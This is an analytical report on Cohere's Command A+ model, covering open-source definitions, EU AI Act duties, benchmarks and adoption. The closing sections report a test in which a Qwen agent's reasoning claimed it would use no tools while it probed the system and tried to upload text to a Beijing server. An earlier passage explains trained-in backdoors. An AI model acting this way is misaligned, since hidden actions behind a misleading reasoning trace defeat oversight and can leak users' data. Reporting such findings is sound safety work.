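Under these requirements, a developer may call even the weights alone open source only if it also publishes the code and data information behind them. Although the OSI has approved the licence Cohere used, Cohere therefore cannot call the model open source under the OSI's definition without releasing more. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* supports this approach and argues that someone will have to check individual AI systems as well as their licences.

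### How Command A+ measures up

| Item | Does the 2024 definition require it? | What Cohere has released for Command A+ |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | All of them, in three formats, under Apache 2.0 |
| Code for running the model | Yes | Support in the open-source programs Transformers and vLLM |
| Training and data-filtering code | Yes | None |
| Data information | Yes | General categories and one named dataset |
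| Technical report | No, though one could supply some of the above | None, only a launch post and a model card |

Command A+ does not meet the definition's requirements for training code and data information. Cohere published a technical report on Command A, the older model with the restrictive licence, which gave a fuller account of how Cohere made that model. The OSAI Index (2025), a European academic project that checks models item by item, overlooked the report in its September 2025 entry on the Command A models, but correctly noted that Cohere gave few details of the training data.

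Some critics think the OSI is too lenient because it asks for information about the data rather than the data itself. The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' freedom to change their software, would call an application nonfree if its developer withheld the training data, even for a good reason such as medical privacy. It says using such an application could still be ethically excusable. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, another non-profit, is less sure what to require, and expects a reasonable answer to take at least a decade.

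Defenders of the compromise reply that developers often have no right to republish the text they trained on. An article on All Things Open gives the example of European copyright law, which lets developers copy works for training but not redistribute them. If open-source AI required full publication of training data, its developers would have to use smaller datasets than their closed rivals.

Other critics think the OSI asks for too much. According to the OSPO Alliance's presentation, none of the leading commercial releases met the definition. A standard that no major company meets may have little influence on companies. But a few developers document their data thoroughly, including the Swiss AI Initiative with its Apertus models, so Cohere could have disclosed much more.

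The missing material matters little to a bank that wants to adapt Command A+ to its own documents. It matters much more to a researcher who wants to know whether the model saw a benchmark's questions during training, or to a security team that wants to check the promise of "zero hidden backdoors" in Cohere's press release. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a model to appear only after a particular trigger. The team can test the weights, but it cannot simply read a trigger off 218 billion numbers, and the training data would give it somewhere else to look. "An open-weight model under an open-source licence" is more accurate than Cohere's shorter description.

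### What the AI Act exempts

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, roughly the companies that release models able to do many tasks. Uploading a model's weights to a public site such as Hugging Face is enough to make a company a provider in the EU. Article 53(2) and a matching clause in Article 54 exempt providers of free and open-source models from some of these duties.

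| Duty | Does the exemption remove it? | What Cohere has published for Command A+ |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request | Yes | Nothing under this heading |
| Give documentation to companies that build the model into their products | Yes | A public documentation page |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | Names a German subsidiary as the provider |
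| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | No | A short description of its measures |
| Publish a summary of the training content | No | A summary dated 31 July 2026 |

The European Commission explained in its 2025 guidelines that the last two duties remain because a developer can release a model's weights under an open licence and still reveal very little about the training data or how it complied with copyright law. The OSI makes the same point about data. But the Commission addresses the problem through a separate duty, so a model can be open source under the AI Act without meeting the OSI's definition.

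A model qualifies only if its developer lets people freely obtain, use, modify and redistribute it, and publishes the weights along with information on its architecture and how to use it. The Commission says a licence does not qualify if it sets a user threshold, like the one in Meta's Llama licence, or allows only non-commercial use. The law firm Slaughter and May also notes the non-commercial restriction in its guide.

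Charging for a model also disqualifies it from the exemption. The Commission names dual licensing, in which academics use a model for free and companies pay. Cohere licensed the older Command models this way. But a developer may sell optional services alongside a free model. Selling Model Vault and North should therefore not disqualify Command A+, since people can download and use the model without buying either.

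The Commission treats the collection of personal data in return for access as a form of payment, unless the developer uses the data only for security. Cohere's download form for Command A would not qualify for this exception, because it also signed people up for marketing emails.

| Condition | Command A (CC BY-NC 4.0) | Command A+ (Apache 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Use for any purpose | Fails, because the licence forbids commercial use | Meets it |
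| No charge for use | Fails, because companies need a separate agreement | Meets it |
| No personal data in return for access | Fails, because of the download form | Meets it |
| Public information on architecture and use | Meets it | Probably meets it |

The last row is marked "probably" because of a minor gap in Cohere's documentation. The Commission expects developers to describe a model's limitations as well as its capabilities. Neither Cohere's documentation page nor the model card for Command A+ has a section on limitations, apart from technical limits such as input length, though Cohere could easily add one.

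The Commission also lets developers restrict dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate and don't unfairly single out particular users. Cohere could probably have forbidden some harmful uses of Command A+ and kept the exemption. Command A's ban on commercial synthetic data would not qualify, because it protects Cohere's business rather than the public.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before that date, such as Command A. Cohere (2025) announced Command A Reasoning on 21 August, less than three weeks too late for this grace period. Because the model also had a non-commercial licence, it was subject to every duty that applies to an ordinary model. Cohere's documentation for it has no section on training data and no link to a summary of that data. Cohere may have written the technical documentation that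 the Act requires, which does not have to be public.

### Cohere's summary of its training data

Cohere's *Public Summary of Training Content for Command A+* (2026) follows the European Commission's official template. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template's aim as a "common minimal baseline". The first version of Cohere's summary is dated more than ten weeks after the model's release and two days before the EU could begin to impose fines.

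Cohere names one dataset, Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. It describes the rest by type:

- It obtained private datasets from third parties, some of which license their data, but says that none of the datasets are publicly known.
- It ran its own web crawler until August 2025, and its suppliers may use crawlers too. Its policy is that crawlers should obey robots.txt, a file in which a website tells automated visitors what they may copy, and should not get around paywalls.
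- It generated synthetic data with Command A and other internal models, and "may use" other AI models as well.
- It may use data from customers on its own hosted service, with identifying details removed, if they permit it.
- It paid specialists to write or improve examples of office tasks.

According to the summary, Cohere collected data up to April 2026, but its documentation gives a knowledge cutoff of 1 April 2025. Both dates could be right if the later data was mostly for teaching the model skills and contained little news, but Cohere does not explain the difference.

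Suppose a newspaper wants to know whether Cohere trained Command A+ on its articles. Common Crawl publishes dated snapshots of the web, and the newspaper could search them for its own pages if it knew which ones Cohere had used, but Cohere doesn't identify them. The template also asks for the names of the most important web domains, but Cohere writes only that they include educational, government, scientific and general content in various languages. The newspaper can conclude only that Cohere might have used its articles.

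The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, gives Cohere's summary a C for both transparency and usefulness in *GPAI Training Transparency*. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the research behind these grades and notes that the summaries are supposed to help people enforce their copyright and data-protection rights. Cohere did poorly by that standard, as did most of the industry. When enforcement began, the lab reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that grades averaged about C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. It found that no provider named the websites it had crawled, and that most of those using Common Crawl did not say which version.

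The lab later gave DeepSeek-V4 a D+ on both measures and Mistral Large 3 the same grades as Command A+. The summary for Kolibri-1, a model from Cohere's merger partner Aleph Alpha, was much more open than Cohere's, and got an A+ for transparency and a C+ for usefulness.

The lab could not find summaries for three other Cohere models that it thinks need one, including North Mini Code. That model's Apache 2.0 licence does not remove the duty to publish a summary. The lab calls its list preliminary and says summaries are often very hard to find, so Cohere may have published them.

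Part of the vagueness comes from the template, which only requires providers to state which of three ranges the amount of text they used falls into: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Open Future, which supported the OSI's definition, complains in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that such broad ranges make it difficult to hold providers accountable.

### The threshold for systemic risk

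The missing token count also matters for the exemption. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses systemic risk, meaning that it could cause harm on a very large scale. A model with systemic risk cannot benefit from the exemption, whatever its licence. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the provider of such a model must also notify the Commission and take steps to make the model safe and secure.

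A common rule of thumb for the number of operations is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, each active parameter accounts for about two operations when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Command A+ has 25 billion active parameters, so it would reach the threshold at

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 25 billion) ≈ 67 trillion tokens

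Cohere has not published its token count, and the ranges in the template are too broad to show whether training passed the threshold. Training on 10 trillion tokens, where the top range begins, would take 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, or 15% of the threshold. The same range also includes 20 trillion tokens, which would reach 30% of the threshold, and 80 trillion, which would reach 120%.

The design of Command A+ makes it less likely to exceed the threshold. Command A, a dense model with 111 billion parameters, would reach it after training on only 15 trillion tokens. But the Commission also counts the computation a provider uses to generate private synthetic data for a model, including data it discards. If Cohere generated a trillion tokens with Command A, that would add about 2.2 × 10²³ operations, or roughly 2% of the threshold.

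Cost would not have kept Cohere below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If an H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for a well-run training job, reaching the threshold takes about 6.9 million GPU-hours. That would cost about $17 million at the $2.39 an hour that VESSL AI charged in March. Command A+ is probably under the threshold, because reaching it would have taken 67 trillion tokens, a great deal of text for a model of this size, but only Cohere can confirm this.

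The secrecy also affects companies that modify the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that trains someone else's model further becomes a provider itself if it uses more than a third of the original computation. If it does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit drops to a third of 10²³ operations, or about 220 billion tokens for Command A+. If Cohere had trained on 10 trillion tokens and published the figure, the limit would be 3.3 trillion. A consultancy training the model on legal documents would rarely come near either limit. A national laboratory teaching it a new language might pass the lower one, and would then have to document its changes and summarise the data it added.

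### Whether the exemption influenced Cohere

Nobody at Cohere has publicly cited the exemption as a reason for choosing Apache 2.0. In its press release, Cohere mentioned the AI Act only to explain why European organisations need a model that handles their languages well. It also promised "regulatory alignment", but attributed this to customers' control over the model, not to the model's legal status.

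Cohere follows the Act closely. On 31 July 2026, the date on its training summary, Cohere (2026) announced that it had signed a voluntary EU code on identifying AI-generated content and called Europe a "critical market and strategic priority". Its lawyers very likely knew about the exemption when the company chose the licence.

However, the exemption saves Cohere little work. Banks and governments would ask for technical documentation even if the law did not, and Cohere already publishes much of what a company building on Command A+ would need. With a German subsidiary as the provider, it does not need a separate EU representative either. The remaining duties are the most likely to cause trouble. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.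 Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission's first demands covered copyright as well as security, and that the commissioner in charge did not name the companies. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the €15 million limit would apply to a company of Cohere's size.

Cohere's other licences are also evidence against this motive. It released Command A Reasoning just after the duties took effect and Tiny Aya in February 2026, both on disqualifying terms. In September, a month after the EU gained the power to fine providers, it chose a non-commercial licence for North Small Translate, though that model may be too specialised to count as general-purpose.

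Cohere's removal of the download form best fits a legal motive, because under the Commission's guidelines Command A+ would have lost the exemption if Cohere had kept the form to find sales contacts. But wanting more downloads would explain the removal equally well.

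## How Command A+ compared with Chinese and US open-weight models

In independent tests from the spring of its release, Command A+ scored far below the leading Chinese open-weight models and slightly below the best American one. Most of Cohere's launch figures compare it with Cohere's older models. Apache 2.0 lets customers use Command A+ for free, but they can also choose from several other free models, so the licence could help Cohere compete only if Command A+ was about as good as those models or better at something customers needed.

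### Gains over Cohere's earlier models

The main comparison in Cohere's launch post is with Command A Reasoning, which was then nine months old. VentureBeat also gives the mathematics scores.

| Test | What the model has to do | Command A Reasoning | Command A+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Telecom | Solve a simulated phone customer's problem by conversation and by using software | 37% | 85% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Complete difficult programming tasks by typing commands into a computer | 3% | 25% |
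| AIME 2025 | Answer competition questions for strong US high-school mathematicians | 57% | 90% |
| North memory test (internal) | Use information from a user's earlier session | 39% | 54% |

τ²-Bench, Terminal-Bench and AIME are public tests that many developers use, though Cohere ran them itself here. It put each of the 30 AIME questions to the model ten times. On average, Command A+ got about 27 questions right and Command A Reasoning about 17. One question is worth more than three percentage points, but a gain of ten questions is too large to put down to luck.

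The memory test is one of three that Cohere built around North. Cohere also reports improvements of 20% on the test where the model answers business questions from files in cloud storage, and 32% on the one where it analyses uploaded spreadsheets. A language model graded the answers in all three. Developers often do this for open-ended work, but these graders make mistakes and can favour a particular style of answer. Outsiders cannot rerun Cohere's tests. Cohere also made its own multilingual version of AIME by translating the questions with Command A Translate.

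Outside testers got results similar to Cohere's on the public tests. Artificial Analysis' *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026) gives about 25% on Terminal-Bench Hard, the same as Cohere's figure. Opper, which resells access to models, lists 81% on τ²-Bench Telecom, compared with Cohere's 85%. A four-point gap is unremarkable on this test because another model plays the customer, so the conversations differ from run to run.

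Command A+ improved on Command A Reasoning, but that model was easy to beat by 2026. The three leading open-weight models scored between 43% and 46% on Terminal-Bench Hard in April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Google's Gemma 4 31B, about a seventh the size of Command A+, scored 36%.

### What a score of 37 meant in May 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, combines the results into a single score called the Intelligence Index. The version it introduced in January 2026 averaged ten tests covering office work, programming, science and factual knowledge. Command A+ scored 37.

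Cohere said that score meant "outperforming other leading open models". The Decoder's *Cohere open-sources its strongest model yet* said it put Command A+ roughly level with Gemma 4 31B and Mistral Medium 3.5, while VentureBeat judged that it put the model behind the latest ones from DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax.

The table gives scores from March to May 2026. The last column is a lower bound, assuming half a byte per parameter and 80 GB per H100. The exception is Command A+, for which the column gives Cohere's stated minimum.

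| Model | Developer | Score | Parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | H100s at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI (China) | 54 | 1,000 | 32 | 7 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | Xiaomi (China) | 54 | 1,000 | 42 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek (China) | 52 | 1,600 | 49 | 10 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | MiniMax (China) | 50 | 230 | 10 | 2 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia (US) | 48 | 550 | 55 | 4 |
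| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | 47 | 284 | 13 | 2 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Alibaba (China) | 46 | 27 | 27 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Alibaba (China) | 42 | 27 | 27 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google (US) | 39 | 31 | 31 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Mistral (France) | 39 | 128 | 128 | 1 |
| Command A+ | Cohere (Canada) | 37 | 218 | 25 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5 35B A3B | Alibaba (China) | 37 | 35 | 3 | 1 |

Cohere's description is the least accurate of the three. Command A+ scored higher than two well-known open-weight models, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but neither was among the leaders. On 30 April, Artificial Analysis reported that the ten highest-scoring open-weight models all came from Chinese companies. The footnote to Cohere's claim is about the Nvidia software that Cohere used in training and names no rival model.

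The Decoder's comparison is fair because Command A+ was only two points behind the models it names. Mistral's score comes from Design for Online's *Mistral* (2026), a directory entry that republishes the tester's data. VentureBeat was also right, since MiniMax's M2.7 was 13 points ahead of Command A+, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 was 14 and DeepSeek V4 Pro was 15.

Cohere compared better with developers outside China. Among their models, only Gemma 4 31B and Mistral Medium 3.5 seem to have scored higher than Command A+ when it came out. Eleven days later, Nvidia announced Nemotron 3 Ultra, which Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Ultra launch announced* (2026) called the most intelligent American open-weight model.

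### Quality for a given amount of hardware

VentureBeat argued that comparing Command A+ directly with the Chinese models leaves out its main attraction, its low hardware requirements. That is a reasonable argument when the comparison is with Kimi K2.6, which needs at least seven H100s, but not when it is with the smaller models in the table.

MiniMax M2.7 has almost the same number of parameters as Command A+ but uses fewer than half as many for each token. DeepSeek V4 Flash is somewhat larger but can still fit on two H100s. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) gives V4 Flash a score of 47, ten points more than Command A+. Cohere could argue that neither model is a perfect substitute. Both handle only text, and M2.7 requires MiniMax's permission for commercial use. Compressing them to 4 bits might also reduce their quality somewhat, whereas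 Cohere trained its 4-bit version to limit this loss.

Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B both accept images, and Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) notes that each fits on one H100 at 16 bits, without compression. Qwen3.5 27B scored five points more than Command A+ and Gemma 4 31B scored two points more, on half the hardware. Both were available more than a month before Command A+. By the time Command A+ came out, Alibaba had already improved on its own model with Qwen3.6 27B, which Design for Online's *Qwen* (2026) lists at 45.8. Qwen3.5 35B A3B matched Command A+ with less than a sixth of its parameters.

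A mixture-of-experts model uses more memory to run faster, so speed might compensate for Command A+'s size. Artificial Analysis measured 281 tokens per second on Cohere's own service, faster than Claude 4.5 Haiku and several other small closed models. But Command A+ needs only slightly less arithmetic per token than the two small open-weight models, since it uses 25 billion parameters for each token, compared with 27 billion for Qwen3.5 27B and 31 billion for Gemma 4 31B.

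The amount a model writes matters too, because the arithmetic needed for an answer is roughly proportional to

active parameters × tokens written

Qwen3.5 27B generated 98 million tokens to complete the index in April, while Gemma 4 31B generated 39 million. Qwen scored three points higher but needed more than twice as much computation. Command A+ is also fairly concise. Its clearest advantage is over Mistral Medium 3.5, which scores similarly but uses all 128 billion of its parameters for every token, and so needs about five times as much computation per token. The difference would be noticeable to a customer serving thousands of employees at once.

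The index also leaves out multilingual performance, one of the things Cohere worked on most. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the index as a mainly text-based English suite, with separate tests for other languages. Command A+ supports 48 languages, and a Greek or Maltese ministry might prefer it to a model with a higher English score. But Google's *Gemma 4* says the Gemma models were trained on more than 140 languages. Cohere's published multilingual results compare Command A+ only with Command A Reasoning, so the ministry would have to test Command A+ and Gemma on its own documents.

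The claim that Command A+ offers the best quality for its hardware is therefore wrong for general work in English. This supports the view that Cohere gave up little by allowing free commercial use. A new customer had little reason to pay a $300,000 annual licence fee when Gemma 4 31B scored slightly higher, needed half as many GPUs and was available under Apache 2.0.

### Few facts, and few wrong answers

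Command A+ ranked first among all the models tested on one measure. Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test asks models factual questions, which they can answer from memory or decline to answer. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A separate figure, the hallucination rate, is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't give the right one.

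Command A+ answered 9% of the questions correctly. Its hallucination rate was 14%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 14% of the other 91%, or about 13% of all questions. It declined the remaining 78%. The shares of questions that other models answered wrongly or declined can be calculated the same way from their scores and hallucination rates.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
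| Command A+ | 9% | 13% | 78% | −4 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 26% | 25% | 49% | +1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43% | 53% | 3% | −10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37% | 60% | 3% | −23 |

A bank might well prefer a model that declines to answer over one that guesses, depending on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a refusal scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −*c*. For every 100 questions, Command A+ then scores 9 − 13*c* and M2.7 scores 26 − 25*c*. Command A+ comes out ahead only if *c* is more than about 1.4, and at that point every model in the table has a negative score, so a customer that careful should not ask any of them for facts from memory.

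It should give the model documents to work from instead, as most of Cohere's customers do. The model's limited factual knowledge then matters much less, because the answer is in the documents. Its habit of declining to answer could be valuable if it also declines when the documents contain no answer, but AA-Omniscience does not test this.

### Where Command A+ stood by December 2026

*Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Command A+* by Artificial Analysis gives the model a score of 13 just before the company moved to version 5 of its index on 27 October. In November, the model scored 6, while the median for open-weight models with more than 150 billion parameters was 23. The model's weights had not changed, but the tests had become much harder.

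Opper lists Command A+ at 25% on Terminal-Bench Hard but only 1% on the newer Terminal-Bench 4.0. The model also scores 2% on AutomationBench, which tests workflows in business software, and 1% on GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning about professional documents. Those are poor results for a model that Cohere sells for office work, even if the tests are strict.

The two Western models that beat Command A+ in May now score slightly below it. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 31B* lists Google's model at 4, and Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Medium 3.5の知能、性能、料金の分析* lists Mistral's at 5. Gemma was ahead on version 4.3, where Doubleword's *Gemma 4 31B* lists it at 19. The order depends on which tests are used, so it is safest to treat the three as about equal.

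In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) compared the leading models over time using a different measure. It is based on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts results from different sets of tests on one scale. For each open-weight model, he found the first publicly available closed model that had reached its score. The lag is the number of days since that closed model came out.

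On 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model overall, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Raschka also points out that the closed developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

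By a similar calculation, Command A+ was roughly nine to thirteen months behind the best closed models at its release. It scored 37 on the Artificial Analysis index, where the best closed model of late April 2025 scored 35. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 39 even on its low reasoning setting, so a closed model must have passed 37 between those dates. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models of early 2026 were four months behind on average.

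Few of Cohere's customers could run the current leaders themselves, though. The next table adds some models that would fit on two H100s, with scores from Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* and *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)*. The scores can shift by a few points, and the first list has Kimi at 341 where Raschka has 337.

| Model | Country | Progress Index | Parameters (billions) | H100s at 4 bits |
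|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | US | 368 | Not public | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 337 | 2,800 | 18 |
| Ergo | US | 323 | 1,100 | 7 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | China | 320 | 180 | 2 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | US | 284 | 120 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | France | 257 | 128 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | 240 | 117 | 1 |

Command A+ probably belongs near Mistral Medium 3.5, because the two are close on version 5. If so, a bank that bought two H100s to run it could now run a much better American model on one of them. With both, it could run Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which is almost as good as Ergo and which Alibaba's licence allows for internal use. Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 52 on the index in August, can run on a smaller machine. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* calls it easily the most capable model that can run on a consumer machine.

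Cohere has done better with a narrower model. Artificial Analysis' *Cohere just released North Mini Code* (2026) gives Cohere's small programming model 27.6 on the general index and 33.4 on coding. GLM-4.7-Flash, a Chinese model of about the same size, scored 25.9 on coding. Cohere may compete more easily in a speciality like coding than with a general model.

### Downloads and hosting companies

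In late June 2026, Cohere Labs' page for the 4-bit version of Command A+ showed 86,408 downloads over the previous month, a respectable number for a model that needs data-centre hardware. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next passed three million downloads in about two months, or some 17 times as many per month. GLM-5.3 reached about 442,000, although it is more than three times the size of Command A+. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Cohere because its figure excludes the 8-bit and 16-bit versions and the counts cover different periods.

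A new open model enters a market that a few developers dominate. When Command A+ launched, BetaKit named Qwen and DeepSeek as the world's most popular open models and reported that Chinese developers had built 41% of the AI models downloaded in 2025. Interconnects also describes the use of open models as extremely concentrated. In October, its author, Nathan Lambert, showed Harvard students a timeline of key open-weight models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists four for 2026, all from Z.ai or Moonshot. The list is Lambert's own selection and omits Gemma 4 and DeepSeek V4 as well as Command A+.

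Download counts are a poor measure of use because they record file requests, not the number of users or the work a model does. A bank might download Command A+ once and copy it to its own servers for 10,000 employees to use. A software company might have 100 temporary machines that each download the files once a day, or 3,000 times a month in total. Fewer than 30 such companies could account for all of Cohere's figure.

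Counts of derivative models that include repackaged copies are also a poor measure of how many people have adapted a model to a new purpose, which Apache 2.0 newly allowed businesses to do. Hugging Face treats Cohere's own 4-bit version as a derivative of the 16-bit one, although Cohere made both and they do the same job.

The number of companies that host a model is a better sign of demand, because each has to set aside expensive GPUs for it. In November Artificial Analysis listed Cohere as the only provider of Command A+, while GLM-5.3 had 29 listings and gpt-oss-120b had 15. The list is incomplete, since Microsoft sells Command A+ on Azure, but the difference is large given that Cohere had allowed every cloud company to host the model six months earlier.

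Quality alone does not explain the lack of hosts. gpt-oss-120b is more than a year old and scored below Command A+ in May, but it uses only about 5 billion parameters per token, so hosts can run it cheaply. Price may be just as important. Artificial Analysis lists Command A+ at $0.00 per token because Cohere offers a limited amount of free API use, and a host that has to charge will struggle to attract people who only want to try the model. Cohere's main customers run models privately, so they are not looking for a public host. The lack of hosts therefore suggests that Command A+ has attracted few start-ups and independent developers, but it is much weaker evidence about banks and governments.

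### Why the effect of the licence is hard to isolate

Suppose that Command A+ had far more downloads than Command A. It would be tempting to credit Apache 2.0, but Cohere changed the model and the licence on the same day. Let *D*(model, licence) be the number of downloads for a given model under a given licence. The difference between the two releases is

*D*(A+, Apache) − *D*(A, NC) = [*D*(A+, Apache) − *D*(A+, NC)] + [*D*(A+, NC) − *D*(A, NC)]

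where NC is the old non-commercial licence. The first bracket is the effect of the licence and the second is the effect of having a better model. Nobody can observe *D*(A+, NC), because Cohere never released Command A+ on those terms. Download figures can therefore give only the sum.

Other changes make the comparison even less reliable. Cohere dropped the download form at the same time, which would have raised the count even if the licence had stayed the same, because automated systems and people in a hurry no longer had to fill it in. Three weeks after the release, within the month that the June figure covers, the US government banned foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, which may have led some organisations to try any model they could run themselves.

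Comparing Cohere with Alibaba does not solve the problem either. Qwen models have many more downloads, but they also scored higher and came in more sizes, and developers already had years of experience with them.

Cohere could test the licence's effect on downloads more cleanly by moving Command A to Apache 2.0 and changing nothing else, including the access form. The weights would stay the same, so a lasting rise in downloads would be good evidence that the old licence had deterred people. The test would probably still understate the effect, because few businesses would now start a project with a model from March 2025.

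## Whether buyers should care where an open-weight model comes from

A bank with two H100s can run Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next for its own staff without paying anyone, and it gets a much stronger model than Command A+. Cohere therefore needs customers who would rather not use a Chinese model, and preferably not an American one either. Some buyers treat a model's country of origin as a security and legal risk, while others think it hardly matters once the weights are on a machine they control.

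### Why isolated weights seem safe

A bank can run downloaded weights without any contact with the developer. If the machine has no outside connection, the bank's documents stay on it, even if a hostile intelligence agency trained the model. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* similarly says that people can run Chinese open-weight models outside the developer's app or API and keep control of their data.

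Hosted services offer no such protection, which worries customers of American developers too. According to Kerner, OpenAI and Anthropic both faced public disputes in September 2026 over what customer data their systems had accessed and kept.

Nathan Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), says some companies refuse to run Chinese models even on their own servers, although their staff know that weights alone cannot send data back to the developer. Because the training data is secret, these companies cannot rule out that a model adds security holes to the code it writes or gradually spreads the Chinese government's views within their business. Isolating the model does not remove either risk, because an engineer may copy its code into a live product and employees read its answers.

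Isolation is also harder to maintain when the model works as an agent. A model without tools can only print a command to upload a file, but agent software will run it. Companies want agents to use email, databases and websites, so cutting off every connection would make many agents useless.

| How the bank uses the model | Can its data leave? | How much does the developer's identity matter? |
|---|---|---|
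| Through the developer's own service | Yes, with every question | A great deal, because the developer receives the data |
| On isolated machines, without tools | No | Somewhat, because of flawed code and biased answers |
| As an agent that can reach only approved addresses | Only to those addresses | Somewhat, and the agent could also damage internal systems |
| As an agent with open internet access | Yes, if it runs the wrong command | More, though any developer's agent can make such a mistake |

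### What Qwen3.8-Flash-Next did in Cohere's test

On 26 October 2026, Cohere published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, which argues against the "comforting idea" that data cannot leave if a customer runs the weights on its own servers. Cohere had tested Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a Microsoft benchmark for agents that do a security analyst's work. The model's defensive task was to write a rule for detecting when someone downloads and runs a malicious script.

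In one run, the model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. It then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had and read the network settings. It also tried to upload a short placeholder text to an Alibaba Cloud storage server in Beijing. Franzen (2026) notes in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that the text contained none of the information the model had just gathered. The upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no route to the internet. When Cohere repeated the task, the model wrote a correct rule.

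Cohere put the rate below one call in 100,000. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports Cohere's calculation that a service handling 10 million agent steps a week could still see up to 100 such attempts. This estimate assumes that ordinary work triggers the behaviour as often as Cohere's tests did, which nobody has shown.

A customer would struggle to find anything this rare before putting a model into use. If a behaviour occurs with probability *p* on each call, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* calls is

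1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is one in 100,000, a trial of 10,000 calls has about a 10% chance of catching it. The bank would need about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance, and more if the true rate is lower.

The mismatch between the model's reasoning and its actions may matter more to the bank than the server's location. Some companies supervise agents by reading their reasoning, but in this case the reasoning contained no warning. Cornelißen quotes Cohere's conclusion that "a reasoning trace is not a security boundary", and advises companies to block outgoing connections by default and record the commands an agent tries to run, which is sensible for an agent from any country.

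### The dispute over the cause

Cohere said it could not tell whether the attempt was deliberate or a leftover from training, and it did not accuse Alibaba of planting the behaviour. Developers train agents in simulated computer systems on tasks such as moving files. If Alibaba ran those simulations on its own cloud, Alibaba addresses would have appeared many times in the model's training, and the model might occasionally reproduce one in the wrong place.

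Most of the researchers who commented thought a training artefact was more likely than espionage. Adam Karvonen, a researcher at Truthful AI, guessed that this was the cause and called the finding overblown. Eugene Cheah, an AI developer, asked whether a future Cohere model would deserve the same suspicion if it produced an address from Cohere's own training environment. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang partly agreed with the critics. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) reports that he told TechCrunch it was "really hard to assign intention" and that Cohere's own models had picked up strange habits in training.

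Some critics thought the model was doing its job. A developer who writes detection rules for a living argued that trying a harmless version of an attack gives a baseline for testing the rule. This explanation fits the details less well, because the rule was supposed to catch a download followed by script execution, and the model attempted an upload.

VentureBeat later looked up the storage location and got an error indicating that it did not exist, though it may have existed when Cohere ran the test. A missing destination makes a deliberate collection scheme less plausible, but an agent that uploads real files to an invented address is still dangerous because someone else could register that address.

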